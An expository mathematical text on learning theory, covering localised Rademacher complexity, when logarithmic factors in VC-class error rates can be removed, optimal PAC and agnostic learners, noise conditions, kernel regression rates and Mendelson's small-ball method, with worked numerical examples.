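Telgarsky and Heimann (2015), in *Fast Rates, Part II*, carry out this calculation for linear predictors with inputs of length at most 1 and a D-Lipschitz loss. They assume that the excess risk of a weight vector w is at least (λ/2)‖w − w*‖², where w* is the best weight vector. Every w in the slice with excess risk at most 4^k·r therefore lies within √(2·4^k·r/λ) of w*. The complexity of that slice is then at most D√(2·4^k·r/(λn)), and dividing by 4^k gives 2^(−k)·D√(2r/(λn)). The sum over k converges, and ERM has excess risk of order D²·ln(1/δ)/(λn), with no logarithm of n.

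Van der Laan calls the log log term an artifact of the peeling argument. The guide's bound with this term uses the critical radius of the predictor class, shifted so that h* is at zero. Its bound without the term uses the critical radius of the star-hull of the transformed class, such as the class of loss differences. This second radius is harder to calculate. When both radii are estimated from covering numbers, they are usually comparable, because forming the star-hull increases the covering numbers only slightly.

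## Classifiers with finite VC dimension: the log(n/d) factor

The fixed point r* depends on how fast the local complexity of a class falls as the radius shrinks. For classifiers that output +1 or −1, the VC dimension d controls this for every distribution, which gives an error rate of d·ln(n/d)/n. Whether the logarithm is necessary depends on the class, the learning algorithm and the noise in the labels.

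### VC dimension

A class shatters a set of k points if its classifiers produce all 2^k labellings of them. The VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Threshold classifiers on a line, which answer +1 up to some t and −1 beyond it, have d = 1 because they can label a single point either way but can't label the left of two points −1 and the right one +1. Half-spaces in m dimensions have d = m + 1.

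A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings of n ≥ d points. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 10^34, out of roughly 10^3010 possible labellings. Massart's lemma then bounds the global Rademacher complexity by √(2d·ln(en/d)/n), which is about 0.126 in this example.

This bound contains a logarithm that a better count removes. David Haussler proved in 1995 that the covering numbers of a VC class satisfy

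ln N(ε) ≤ c·d·ln(1/ε) for every ε ≤ 1/2,

whatever the distribution, and in particular whatever the sample size. (As before, c is a constant that may change from line to line.) As for a class with d smoothly varying parameters, Dudley's integral then gives a global complexity of at most c√(d/n). Leaving the constant aside, that is 0.032 in the example.

### The fixed point of a VC class

Bartlett and colleagues combine Haussler's bound with their localisation theorem. Let f be the zero-one loss of a classifier. These losses have the same VC dimension d as the classifiers. Since f² = f, the variance of f is at most Pf, and the theorem applies with T(f) = Pf² and β = 1. As the sub-root function, take

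ψ(r) = 10·R_n({f in the star-hull: Pf² ≤ r}) + 11 ln n/n.

The term 11 ln n/n ensures that, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, every function in the star-hull with Pf² ≤ r* also satisfies P_n f² ≤ 2r*. On the sample, these functions have root-mean-square size at most √(2r*), so Dudley's integral can stop there:

R_n ≤ c√(d/n) ∫_0^√(2r*) √(ln(1/ε)) dε ≤ c√(d·r*·ln(1/r*)/n).

The last step holds because √(ln(1/ε)) changes slowly. The integral is therefore close to the length of the interval times the integrand at its upper end. Setting r* = ψ(r*) and solving gives r* ≤ c·d·ln(1/r*)/n, apart from the term in ln n/n, which is no larger in order when n ≥ 2d. Either r* is below d/n already, or ln(1/r*) is at most ln(n/d). In both cases r* is at most of order d·ln(n/d)/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

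L(h) ≤ (K/(K − 1))·L̂(h) + cK(d·ln(n/d) + τ)/n.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, d·ln(n/d)/n is 0.007, while √(d/n) is 0.032. Bartlett and colleagues noted in 2005 that (log n)/n was the best known rate.

The derivation is wasteful in using Haussler's bound to cover the whole class at scale ε, since only functions of size up to √(2r*) matter. If (√r/ε)^(cd) functions were enough to cover the ball of radius √r, the integral would be of order √r and r* would be of order d/n, as it is for linear combinations of d features. The logarithm is therefore avoidable if small balls in the class can be covered this efficiently, but it may be necessary if a small ball contains almost as many distinguishable classifiers as the whole class.

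### Thresholds do not need the logarithm

Suppose a threshold t* labels every point correctly. A classifier with threshold t errs exactly between t and t*, so the losses with mean at most r are indicators of intervals that start at t* and have probability at most r. Such an interval contains at most about nr sample points. As t moves away from t*, the sum of the random signs in the interval is a random walk of about nr steps, whose maximum is of order √(nr). The local complexity is therefore at most c√(r/n), and its fixed point is of order 1/n.

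A direct argument confirms this. If ERM has error above ε, then no training example fell in the interval of probability ε just to the left of t*, or none fell in the matching interval just to the right. This happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^n ≤ 2e^(−εn). With 95% confidence, the error is therefore at most ln(40)/n, or about 0.0004 at n = 10,000. This bound has no log n factor, so for this class the logarithm in the general bound comes only from the proof.

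### A class where ERM can miss a point

Now take N equally likely points, all with true label −1. The class contains the classifier that labels every point −1 and, for each point, the classifier that labels only that point +1. No classifier labels two points +1, so d = 1.

If some point is missing from the sample, the classifier that answers +1 on that point makes no training errors. ERM may choose it, and its risk is then 1/N. A small N makes this mistake expensive, but also makes it likely that the sample covers every point. The expected number of unseen points is

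N(1 − 1/N)^n ≈ N·e^(−n/N).

With N = n/ln n, the expected number of unseen points is 1/ln n, so N is slightly too small. Doubling N to 2n/ln n raises the expected number to 2√n/ln n, which grows with n. At n = 10,000, N is 2,171 and about 22 points remain unseen on average. The chance that the sample covers all 2,171 points is below one in a billion. An ERM that misclassifies one unseen point has risk 1/N = ln n/(2n), or 0.00046. Any factor above 1 would work in place of 2 for large enough n, so the risk can come arbitrarily close to ln n/n.

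Here any bound that covers every ERM rule needs the logarithm, because ERM may choose any classifier with no training errors. The learning problem itself does not require it, since the rule that answers −1 everywhere unless the sample contains a positive example avoids it. If the true classifier has a positive point of probability p, this rule errs only when the sample misses that point, so its expected error is p(1 − p)^n, which is below 1/(en) + 1/n² for every p. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved more generally that when the sets of positive points in a class are closed under intersection, choosing the smallest set consistent with the data has error of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

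### The star number

Thresholds and single points differ in the number of ways a classifier can change on just one point. The star number s is the largest number of points x_1, …, x_s for which the class contains a classifier f_0 and, for each i, a classifier that differs from f_0 on x_i and on none of the other points. Thresholds have s = 2 because a threshold between two neighbouring points can move left past one or right past the other. The single-point class has s = N, which is infinite on an infinite domain. Half-planes also have infinite star number, since a line can cut off any one of arbitrarily many points on a circle.

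A symmetry argument connects s to the error of ERM. If L* = 0 and we draw n + 1 points, the classifiers consistent with the first n labels can disagree about the last point only if one of them matches h* on the other n points and differs from it on the last. By the definition of s, at most s of the n + 1 points can have this property. Each point is equally likely to be the last, so the region where consistent classifiers disagree has expected probability at most s/(n + 1).

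ERM can err only in that region. After half the sample, the region has probability of order s/n, and about s of the remaining examples fall inside it. The general VC bound, applied within the region, gives a conditional error of order d·ln(s/d)/s. Multiplying by s/n leaves d·ln(s/d)/n, with no dependence on n in the logarithm. Hanneke's full bound for every consistent learner is of order

(d·ln(min(s, n)/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

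For a fixed class, all consistent learners reach the 1/n rate on every distribution if and only if the star number s is finite. If s is infinite, the best guarantee that holds for all of them is of order log n/n. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) notes that s is infinite except for some relatively simple VC classes.

### Local entropy

Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, directly measure how many distinguishable classifiers a small ball contains. For a sample of n points and a radius r, they take a set of classifiers that each disagree with some fixed classifier, the centre, on at most r points and with one another on more than r/2. M(k) is the largest possible size of such a set over all samples, centres and radii r ≥ k. If L* = 0, the expected error of ERM is at most of order k*/n, where k* is the largest whole number k with k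 ≤ ln M(k).

For thresholds, M(k) stays below a constant, so k* does too. On a sample with n/k distinct points, each repeated k times, the single-point classifiers lie at distance k from the all-negative one and 2k from each other. Hence M(k) ≥ n/k for this class, and k* is of order ln n. This recovers the example with n/ln n points.

The proof of this bound subtracts from each function's random sum a penalty proportional to the function's own size, and studies

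E_σ max_f Σ_i (σ_i f(x_i) − a·f(x_i)), for a constant a > 0.

Among M loss functions that equal 1 on k points, the largest random sum is about √(2k·ln M). Subtracting the penalty ak leaves √(2k·ln M) − ak, which is at most ln M/(2a). Dividing by n gives a rate of ln M/n, whereas the ordinary Rademacher complexity would give √(ln M/n). Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke also show that, in the noiseless case, k*/n is at most a constant times the worst-case fixed point of the local Rademacher complexity, so their bound is never worse in order.

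The table gives the resulting rates for the worst choice of ERM when L* = 0, omitting constants.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | ERM rate | Rate at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| At most d positive points | d | infinite | d·ln(n/d)/n | 0.0069 for d = 10 |
| Any labels on d − 1 fixed points, at most one positive elsewhere | d | infinite | (d + ln n)/n | 0.0019 for d = 10 |
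| Half-spaces in two or more dimensions | d | infinite | d·ln(n/d)/n | 0.0069 for d = 10 |

Two of these classes have the same d and infinite star number s as half-spaces, but one of them has a smaller error, so d and s together do not determine the rate of ERM.

### Learners that remove the logarithm

For any learner and any d, some class of VC dimension d and some distribution with L* = 0 force an error of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. Whether a learner could match this bound for every class was a long-standing question in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which studies guarantees that hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The one-inclusion graph algorithm had achieved an expected error of order d/n in 1994. Hanneke (2015) first achieved the high-probability version in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, using a majority vote of ERM classifiers trained on overlapping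 parts of the data.

Voting helps because a second classifier can correct the errors of the first. Suppose that one classifier errs on a region of probability p, and train another on m independent examples. About pm of these fall in the region, so the second classifier errs on a fraction of at most d·ln(pm/d)/(pm) of it, constants aside. The probability that both err is then

p·d·ln(pm/d)/(pm) = d·ln(pm/d)/m.

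If the first classifier is an ERM with p = d·ln(m/d)/m, the factor ln(m/d) drops to ln ln(m/d), which for m/d = 1,000 is a fall from 6.9 to 1.9. Hans Simon applied this argument repeatedly and obtained a factor that grows extremely slowly. Hanneke's construction is recursive. Its first classifier is itself a majority vote with error at most c·d/m, so ln(pm/d) is at most ln c, which does not depend on m.

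Later work simplified the algorithm. Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging, which trains each voter on a random resample of the data, is also optimal. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) constructs an optimal learner that runs ERM only on samples of 550d examples. Its training time, excluding the ERM runs, is nearly linear in n. In *Majority-of-Three* (2024), Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues studied an even simpler rule that trains one ERM on each third of the data and takes the majority vote. They proved that its expected error is of order d/n.

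We can check this by hand in the single-point example. The majority errs on a point only if two of the three classifiers choose it. A classifier trained on m = n/3 examples chooses a given point with probability at most (1 − 1/N)^m, because the point must be missing from its sample. Two independent classifiers therefore agree on a wrong point with probability at most e^(−m/N), and the majority's error is then 1/N. The product e^(−m/N)/N is at most 1/(em) for every N. Summing this bound over the three pairs of classifiers gives an expected error of at most 9/(en), about 3.3/n, while a single ERM can have an error close to ln n/n.

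Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the corresponding high-probability bound, 10^7·(d + ln(1/δ))/n, in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. An earlier analysis had an extra doubly logarithmic factor. The constant is so large that for d = 10 and δ = 0.05 the bound falls below 1 only after 130 million examples, so the theorem establishes the rate but does not give a useful error estimate at ordinary sample sizes.

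### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting L* can be positive, and the theorem of the previous section gives ERM an excess risk of order √(L*·r*) + r*, with r* = d·ln(n/d)/n. The logarithm in the square-root term is larger than necessary. *Towards Problem-dependent Optimal Learning Rates* (Xu and Zeevi, 2020) evaluates ψ at a multiple of L* instead of bounding it by √(L*·r*). For a VC class this gives √(d·L*·ln(1/L*)/n), up to constants, when L* is small but above r*. If L* stays fixed as n grows, ln(1/L*) is constant and the rate is √(d/n), as in the global bound.

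Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed both logarithms with a different learner. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ ≤ 1/2, it satisfies

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + C(√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n).

This is the optimistic rate with R = d, and it matches a lower bound for all learners at every fixed L*. The best earlier result of this form had a log⁵(n/d) factor in the last term. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and L* = 0.01, the new rate is 0.0042 without constants and confidence terms, compared with 0.014 for ERM. But the proved constant C is 7·10^8, so here too the result is only about the rate.

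The learner starts from a rule that predicts each label in a sample from all the others. The possible labellings of n points correspond to the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one label. When one label is hidden, the remaining labels match two neighbouring corners, and the rule must choose one. On the true labelling, the rule makes one mistake for each edge at that corner where it chooses the other end.

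Mathiasen and colleagues show how to make these choices so that every labelling has at most

k + 120√(dk) + 7202d

mistakes, where k is the number of errors of the best classifier in the class. To find them, the proof fits classifiers to random halves of the points and considers their predictions on the other halves. The VC dimension enters only through the log-free bound on global Rademacher complexity. Averaging the rule over growing portions of the sample then turns it into a classifier for new points. That classifier need not belong to the original class.

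The coefficient 1 in front of k matters because a larger one, as in Philip Long's older rule, would leave a multiple of L* in the excess risk however large n became.

### Massart noise: the logarithm returns

A small L* is not the only route to a fast rate. Write η(x) for the probability that the label at x is +1. Massart's noise condition requires that the class contain the best possible classifier, which answers +1 exactly when η(x) > 1/2, and that for some margin γ > 0

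|2η(x) − 1| ≥ γ for every x.

Labels then differ from the best prediction with probability at most (1 − γ)/2. A classifier h that disagrees with h* on a set of probability q has excess risk at least γq, while the variance of the loss difference is at most q. The variance is therefore at most 1/γ times the excess risk, which is the Bernstein condition with β = 1/γ.

Repeating the fixed-point calculation with this β gives r* of order (d/(nγ²))·ln(nγ²/d), and the excess risk is of order r*/β. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, prove that ERM has expected excess risk of order

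(d/(nγ))·(1 + ln(nγ²/d)) if γ > √(d/n),

and of order √(d/n) for smaller margins. Suppose that d = 10, n = 10,000 and every label is wrong with probability 1/4, so γ = 1/2 and L* = 1/4. Without constants, the bound is 0.013. A bound that uses only L*, √(L*·d(1 + ln(n/d))/n), is 0.044.

No learner can improve on d/(nγ) in general when γ > √(d/n). Massart and Nédélec also show that no learner can avoid the logarithm for half-spaces in two or more dimensions, up to a factor of 1 − γ. Hanneke's work on refined error bounds extends this to all VC classes. Under Massart noise, the best rate any learner can guarantee is 1/n if the star number is finite and (log n)/n if it is infinite.

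The single-point class shows why voting no longer helps. Suppose one of N equally likely points has label +1 with probability (1 + γ)/2, and all others have label +1 with probability (1 − γ)/2. Without noise, a single positive example identifies the special point. With noise, ordinary points also produce positive labels, and a few of them will have as high a share of positive labels as the special point unless each point appears about (ln N)/γ² times. If N is somewhat larger than nγ²/ln N, the sample is therefore too small to identify the special point. Missing it adds γ/N to the risk, or about ln N/(nγ). The factor 1 − γ in the lower bound for half-spaces is consistent with this, since it is zero when the labels have no noise.

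When the margin is bounded away from 0 and 1 and the class satisfies a regularity condition, Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke prove matching upper and lower bounds in terms of local entropy. ERM is then optimal up to constants, including constants inside the fixed point.

### Tsybakov noise

Massart's condition fails if η(x) passes continuously through 1/2. Tsybakov's weaker condition allows this. It requires only that q, the probability of disagreement with h*, is at most a constant times the excess risk raised to a power κ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose x is uniform on [−1, 1], η(x) = (1 − x)/2, and the class consists of thresholds. The best threshold is 0. A threshold at t > 0 disagrees with it with probability t/2, but has excess risk of only t²/4, because the labels near 0 are almost random. So q is the square root of the excess risk, and κ = 1/2.

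Tsybakov's condition implies the weaker variance condition of the previous section, because the variance of the loss difference is at most q. For a VC class, the local complexity is then at most of order √(d·r^κ·ln(n/d)/n), and solving for the fixed point gives

r = (d·ln(n/d)/n)^(1/(2−κ)).

At κ = 1 this is the rate under Massart noise with a fixed margin. For κ = 1/2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the rate without the logarithm is 0.01.

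Alexandre Tsybakov's original theorem measures the size of the class by its bracketing entropy, the logarithm of the number of pairs of lower and upper functions, at most ε apart, needed to enclose every classifier. If this entropy grows more slowly than ε^(−ρ), with ρ < 1, the rate for ERM is n^(−1/(2−κ(1−ρ))). A larger ρ allows a richer class but makes the exponent smaller. As ρ approaches 0, the exponent approaches the 1/(2 − κ) of VC classes.

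## Kernel regression with squared loss, with bounded and unbounded targets

When predictions and targets stay within a fixed range, squared loss satisfies the Bernstein condition on any convex class, so the rate depends on the local complexity. For kernel classes, a sequence of eigenvalues determines this complexity almost exactly.

### Kernel classes

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). A kernel must be positive definite, meaning that Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative, whatever the inputs and weights. It defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made up of the weighted sums Σ_i α_i k(x_i, ·) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is the double sum above, so smooth functions tend to have smaller norms than wiggly ones.

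The kernel class H contains all functions in this space with norm at most 1. A ball of another radius only rescales the problem. If k(x, x) ≤ 1 for every x, the functions in H take values between −1 and 1. Bartlett and colleagues study kernel regression as ERM over H with squared loss.

For a given distribution of inputs, we can describe H by coordinates. There are functions φ_1, φ_2, … with mean square 1 and E[φ_i φ_j] = 0 for i ≠ j, and eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0, such that H consists of the functions

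h = Σ_i a_i φ_i with Σ_i a_i²/λ_i ≤ 1.

The mean square of h is Ph² = Σ_i a_i². The class is therefore an ellipsoid that extends a distance √λ_i in direction φ_i. The eigenvalues sum to the average of k(x, x), so they tend to zero, and how fast they do determines the learning rate.

### Why convexity gives the Bernstein condition

Let h* be the best predictor in a convex class, and h any other predictor in it. Convexity means that the class also contains every mixture h* + t(h − h*) with t between 0 and 1. Under squared loss, the risk of this mixture is

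L* + 2t·E[(h*(x) − y)(h(x) − h*(x))] + t²·P(h − h*)².

For small t, the term in t outweighs the term in t². If the expectation were negative, some mixture would have a risk below L*, which is impossible. So the expectation is at least zero, and setting t = 1 gives

L(h) − L* ≥ P(h − h*)².

A predictor with nearly optimal risk must therefore be close to h*. This step holds for any distribution of the targets with finite variance.

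The second step uses boundedness. The difference between the two losses is (h − h*)(h + h* − 2y). If predictions and targets lie between −M and M, its size is at most 4M|h − h*|, and therefore

Var(ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*}) ≤ 16M²·P(h − h*)² ≤ 16M²·(L(h) − L*).

This is the Bernstein condition with β = 16M².

When the class is not convex, ERM can have an excess risk of order 1/√n, as in the earlier example of two constant classifiers. Switching to squared loss does not change this, since it only multiplies the zero-one loss by 4. If the class also includes all the constants in between, ERM predicts the average label, and its expected excess risk is the variance of that average, which is at most 1/n.

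### The local complexity of a kernel class

Take a function in H with Ph² ≤ r. Its coefficients satisfy both Σ_i a_i²/λ_i ≤ 1 and Σ_i a_i²/r ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

Σ_i a_i²/min(r, λ_i) ≤ 2.

The correlation of h with the random signs is Σ_i a_i Z_i, where Z_i = (1/n) Σ_j σ_j φ_i(x_j) has mean square 1/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this correlation is at most √2 times the square root of Σ_i min(r, λ_i)·Z_i². Averaging over the signs and the sample gives

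R_n({h ∈ H: Ph² ≤ r}) ≤ √((2/n) Σ_i min(r, λ_i)).

Bartlett and colleagues quote this bound together with a lower bound of the same form. If λ_1 ≥ 1/n, then for every r ≥ 1/n the local complexity is at least a constant times √((1/n) Σ_i min(r, λ_i)). The eigenvalue formula is therefore tight up to a constant, whereas the covering-number estimate for VC classes can be too large by a logarithmic factor.

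In the localisation theorem the ball is centred on h*, not on zero. The difference of two functions in H has norm at most 2, so half of it lies in H, and recentring changes only constants. With bounded targets, the excess risk of kernel regression is then at most a constant times r* + τ/n, where r* solves

r² = (2/n) Σ_i min(r, λ_i).

### Three spectra

**Finite rank.** If only d eigenvalues are positive, the sum is at most dr, so r* ≤ 2d/n. This bound has no log factor, which agrees with the earlier result for linear combinations of d features.

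**Polynomial decay.** Let λ_i = i^(−2), as happens up to constants for functions on an interval whose slope has a bounded mean square. About 1/√r eigenvalues exceed r. They contribute r each, or √r in total, and the smaller eigenvalues add about another √r. The equation becomes r² = 4√r/n, with the solution

r* = (4/n)^(2/3) ≈ 2.5·n^(−2/3).

At n = 10^6 this is 0.00025. Without localisation, the full sum Σ_i λ_i = π²/6 replaces the truncated sum, and the formula gives 0.0018. More generally, λ_i = i^(−2a) with a > 1/2 gives a rate of n^(−2a/(2a+1)), which approaches 1/n as a grows and the class becomes smoother, and 1/√n as a falls to 1/2.

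If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, with λ_i = e^(−i), then about ln(1/r) of them exceed r, and the rest add up to a constant times r. So r* is about (2/n)·ln(1/r*), which is of order (ln n)/n.

The table compares the three cases at n = 10^6, leaving out the constants of the localisation theorem.

| Eigenvalues | Order of r* | Number of λ_i above r* | r* | Without localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
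| 1/10 for i ≤ 10, then 0 | d/n | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.0014 |
| i^(−2) | n^(−2/3) | 62 | 0.00025 | 0.0018 |
| e^(−i) | (ln n)/n | 10 | 0.000022 | 0.0011 |

The logarithm in the last row comes from the number of directions whose eigenvalues exceed r*. As n grows, r* falls and this number rises, so the learner has to estimate more coefficients. The effective dimension of the class therefore grows like ln n.

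No learner can avoid this logarithm. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 with mean h*(x), the φ_i are bounded, and h* has a coefficient of either +1/√n or −1/√n in each of the first m directions, with unknown signs. Such a function belongs to H if (e + e² + … + e^m)/n ≤ 1, which allows m = 13 at n = 10^6 and about ln n in general. The sample determines each coefficient only with a standard error of about 1/√n, so the best guess at a sign is wrong about 16% of the time. Each direction therefore adds at least a constant times 1/n to the expected excess risk, and together they add at least a constant times (ln n)/n. For λ_i = i^(−2), the same construction allows about n^(1/3) directions, so n^(−2/3) is also the true rate.

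### Estimating the rate from the Gram matrix

The eigenvalues λ_i depend on the unknown distribution of inputs. The sample version uses the normalised Gram matrix, whose entries are k(x_i, x_j)/n. If its eigenvalues are λ̂_1 ≥ … ≥ λ̂_n, the empirical local complexity satisfies

R̂_n({h ∈ H: P_n h² ≤ r}) ≤ √((2/n) Σ_i min(r, λ̂_i)).

Bartlett and colleagues solve the corresponding fixed-point equation and obtain, up to a constant,

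r̂* ≤ min_{0≤m≤n} { m/n + √((1/n) Σ_{i>m} λ̂_i) }.

The number m separates the directions the learner estimates from those it treats as small. Taking m = 0 gives the slow rate 1/√n. If the sample eigenvalues decay exponentially, choosing m of order ln n makes the square root negligible, and the bound is of order (ln n)/n. If they are close to i^(−2) and n = 10^6, m = 100 makes both terms about 0.0001. The bound requires only the eigenvalues of a matrix that kernel methods already use, and Bartlett and colleagues suggest the bound as a heuristic for choosing a kernel.

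### Where the proof uses boundedness

These results exclude the most common model in statistics, in which y = h*(x) plus normal noise, because normal noise is unbounded. *Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) traces the restriction to two tools used in the proof. Talagrand's inequality requires functions with a bounded range, and the contraction lemma requires a Lipschitz loss, but the squared loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded interval. Mendelson sees no realistic way to extend the proof to unbounded functions without a new argument.

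One workaround is to truncate the targets at some level M and bound the probability that any target exceeds it. For normal noise with variance v, the largest of n values is about √(2v·ln n), so M² has to grow like v·ln n, and the Bernstein constant 16M² puts an extra factor of ln n in the bound. This factor is an artifact of the proof, since ordinary least squares with d features has an excess risk of order vd/n. For noise whose tail probability falls only like t^(−4), the largest value is about n^(1/4), so M² grows like √n and truncation weakens the rate from d/n to d/√n.

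Heavy-tailed noise also makes ERM itself less reliable. For example, when the class contains all constants, ERM with squared loss returns the average target. Suppose the noise is +√(n/δ) or −√(n/δ), each with probability δ/(2n), and zero otherwise, so its variance is 1. With probability close to δ, one nonzero value appears in the sample and shifts the average by 1/√(nδ), which produces an excess risk of 1/(nδ). At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the outlier has size 447 and the excess risk is 0.002. Under normal noise with the same variance, the excess risk exceeds 0.0004 only about 5% of the time. So if we assume only a finite variance, the factor ln(1/δ) in the guarantee for ERM must become 1/δ, but the dependence on n can remain 1/n.

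*Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) attributes such outliers to heavy tails combined with a loss that grows quickly, and limits their effect by using a different loss. The Huber loss, for instance, is quadratic for errors up to some size g and linear beyond it. In the example, the outlier moves the Huber minimiser by only about g/n, or 0.0001 when g = 1, compared with 0.045 for the average.

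### The small-ball method

Mendelson starts from the observation that learning needs only half of what concentration inequalities provide. Write ξ = h*(x) − y for the noise. The average loss difference between h and h* on the sample is

P_n(ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*}) = P_n(h − h*)² + 2P_n[ξ(h − h*)].

For ERM, the left side is at most zero. If the quadratic term exceeds the size of the noise term for every h whose root-mean-square distance from h*, √(P(h − h*)²), is greater than ρ, then ERM must choose a predictor within ρ of h*. The argument needs a lower bound on the quadratic term but no upper bound.

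Lower bounds on an average of squares are much easier to obtain than two-sided bounds. In Mendelson's example, a variable Z has |Z| = 2√n with probability 1/n² and |Z| = 1 otherwise, so its mean square is about 1 + 4/n. A sample of n values contains at least one with |Z| = 2√n with probability at least 1/(2n), and the average of Z² is then at least 4. So a two-sided bound on the average cannot hold with the exponentially small failure probability that Talagrand's inequality gives for bounded functions. The lower bound, that the average of Z² is at least half its expectation, never fails here, because Z² is always at least 1.

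The general condition is that functions must not be almost zero most of the time. The small-ball condition requires constants u > 0 and q > 0 such that

Pr(|f(x)| ≥ u·√(Pf²)) ≥ q

for every difference f of two functions in the class. If x is normally distributed and f is linear, then f(x) is normal too, and the condition holds with u = 1/2 and q = 0.61. For a single f, at least nq/2 of the n sample values satisfy this inequality, except with a probability exponentially small in n. Since each of them contributes at least u²·Pf² to the sum of squares, it follows that

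P_n f² ≥ (qu²/2)·Pf².

Very large values of f can only help. To extend this to the whole class, Mendelson counts the large values. The count involves only quantities between 0 and 1, so concentration inequalities for bounded variables apply even when f is unbounded.

The result contains two critical radii in place of one. The first, ρ_1, is the smallest ρ for which

R_n({h − h*: P(h − h*)² ≤ ρ²}) ≤ γ_1·ρ.

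Beyond ρ_1, the quadratic term is at least a constant times its expectation. The second, ρ_2, is the smallest ρ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ/4, the largest value of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i ξ_i (h − h*)(x_i) over the same set is at most γ_2·ρ². Beyond ρ_2, the noise term is too small to cancel the quadratic one. The constants γ_1 and γ_2 depend on u and q. On a convex class, ERM satisfies

√(P(ĥ − h*)²) ≤ 2·max(ρ_1, ρ_2)

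with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where c depends on q. If the noise has mean zero at every input, P(ĥ − h*)² is exactly the excess risk.

For linear combinations of d features, the local complexity is at most ρ√(d/n). Since both sides of the condition for ρ_1 are proportional to ρ, ρ_1 is zero once n exceeds a constant times d. If the noise is independent of the inputs and has variance v, the noise term is typically of order ρ√(vd/n), so ρ_2² is of order vd/n for fixed δ. The classical theorem would give M²d/n, and M² can be far larger than v. If we know only that v is finite, Markov's inequality introduces a factor of 1/δ, consistent with the outlier example.

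When there is no noise, ERM can choose any predictor that agrees with h* on every training input. These predictors form the version space, and ERM's error is at most the distance from h* to the farthest of them. Mendelson shows that the radius ρ_1 is an upper bound on this distance and is often of the same order.

The method also improves the bounds for some bounded problems. Take linear predictors whose absolute weights sum to at most R, inputs made of p independent random signs, and bounded noise with variance v. For n below a constant times p², the classical bound on P(ĥ − h*)² is of order

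(R²/√n)·√(ln(2p/√n)).

The classical bound does not depend on the noise variance v, because the contraction lemma replaces each ξ_i by its largest possible value. Mendelson's bound is of order vp/n once n exceeds constant multiples of both p and p²v/R². With R = 1, p = 1,000, n = 10,000, all constants equal to 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the classical bound is 0.017 and Mendelson's is 0.00001. Without noise, Mendelson's bound is zero.

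The small-ball condition excludes other classes, however. A function that equals 1 on a set of probability s and 0 elsewhere has root-mean-square size √s, but it differs from zero only with probability s, so q can be at most s. If a class has differences of this kind for arbitrarily small s, as thresholds do, no positive q works for it. Kernel classes with λ_i = i^(−2) on an interval fail similarly because they contain small copies of arbitrarily narrow bumps. *Learning bounded subsets of L_p* (2020) also points out that the heavy-tailed arguments can fail for bounded classes. The classical theorem covers these classes, so Mendelson's method does not generalise it. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) extends the approach to dependent examples.

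### Offset Rademacher complexity

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, combine Mendelson's one-sided view with a tool from online learning and avoid the fixed point altogether. Their starting point is that the convexity argument works on the sample as well as on the distribution. ERM minimises L̂ over a convex class, so the same mixtures show that

L̂(h*) − L̂(ĥ) ≥ P_n(ĥ − h*)².

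The classical proof uses only the fact that the left side is not negative. The stronger inequality says that if ERM lands far from h*, its training error must be lower than that of h* by a definite amount. Adding it to the excess risk gives

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ (L(ĥ) − L*) − (L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*)) − P_n(ĥ − h*)².

We can now take the supremum over the entire class, because the last term penalises distant predictors. For bounded functions and targets, symmetrisation and contraction bound the expected excess risk by a constant times the offset Rademacher complexity

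E sup_g { (1/n) Σ_i (σ_i g(x_i) − c·g(x_i)²) },

where g ranges over the differences h − h*. A large g may correlate well with the signs, but its square grows faster than this correlation. The proof of the local-entropy bound for VC classes uses the same device, with a penalty proportional to the function's size.

For linear functions g(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ in d dimensions, with no limit on w, the expression inside the braces is a quadratic function of w that we can maximise exactly. Let S = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, and assume that this matrix is invertible. The maximum is

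(1/(4cn))·(Σ_i σ_i x_i)ᵀ S^(−1) (Σ_i σ_i x_i).

Averaging over the signs removes the cross terms and leaves Σ_i x_iᵀ S^(−1) x_i = d, so the offset complexity is d/(4cn). The ordinary Rademacher complexity of this class is infinite.

A similar calculation works for kernel classes. In the coordinates of the Gram matrix, each of the first m directions contributes at most Z_i²/(4c), as in the linear case. For the remaining directions, we drop the penalty and use the limit on the norm. For functions of norm at most 1, the offset complexity is therefore at most

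m/(4cn) + √((1/n) Σ_{i>m} λ̂_i)

for every m. Apart from constants, this is the bound that Bartlett and colleagues obtain by solving a fixed-point equation.

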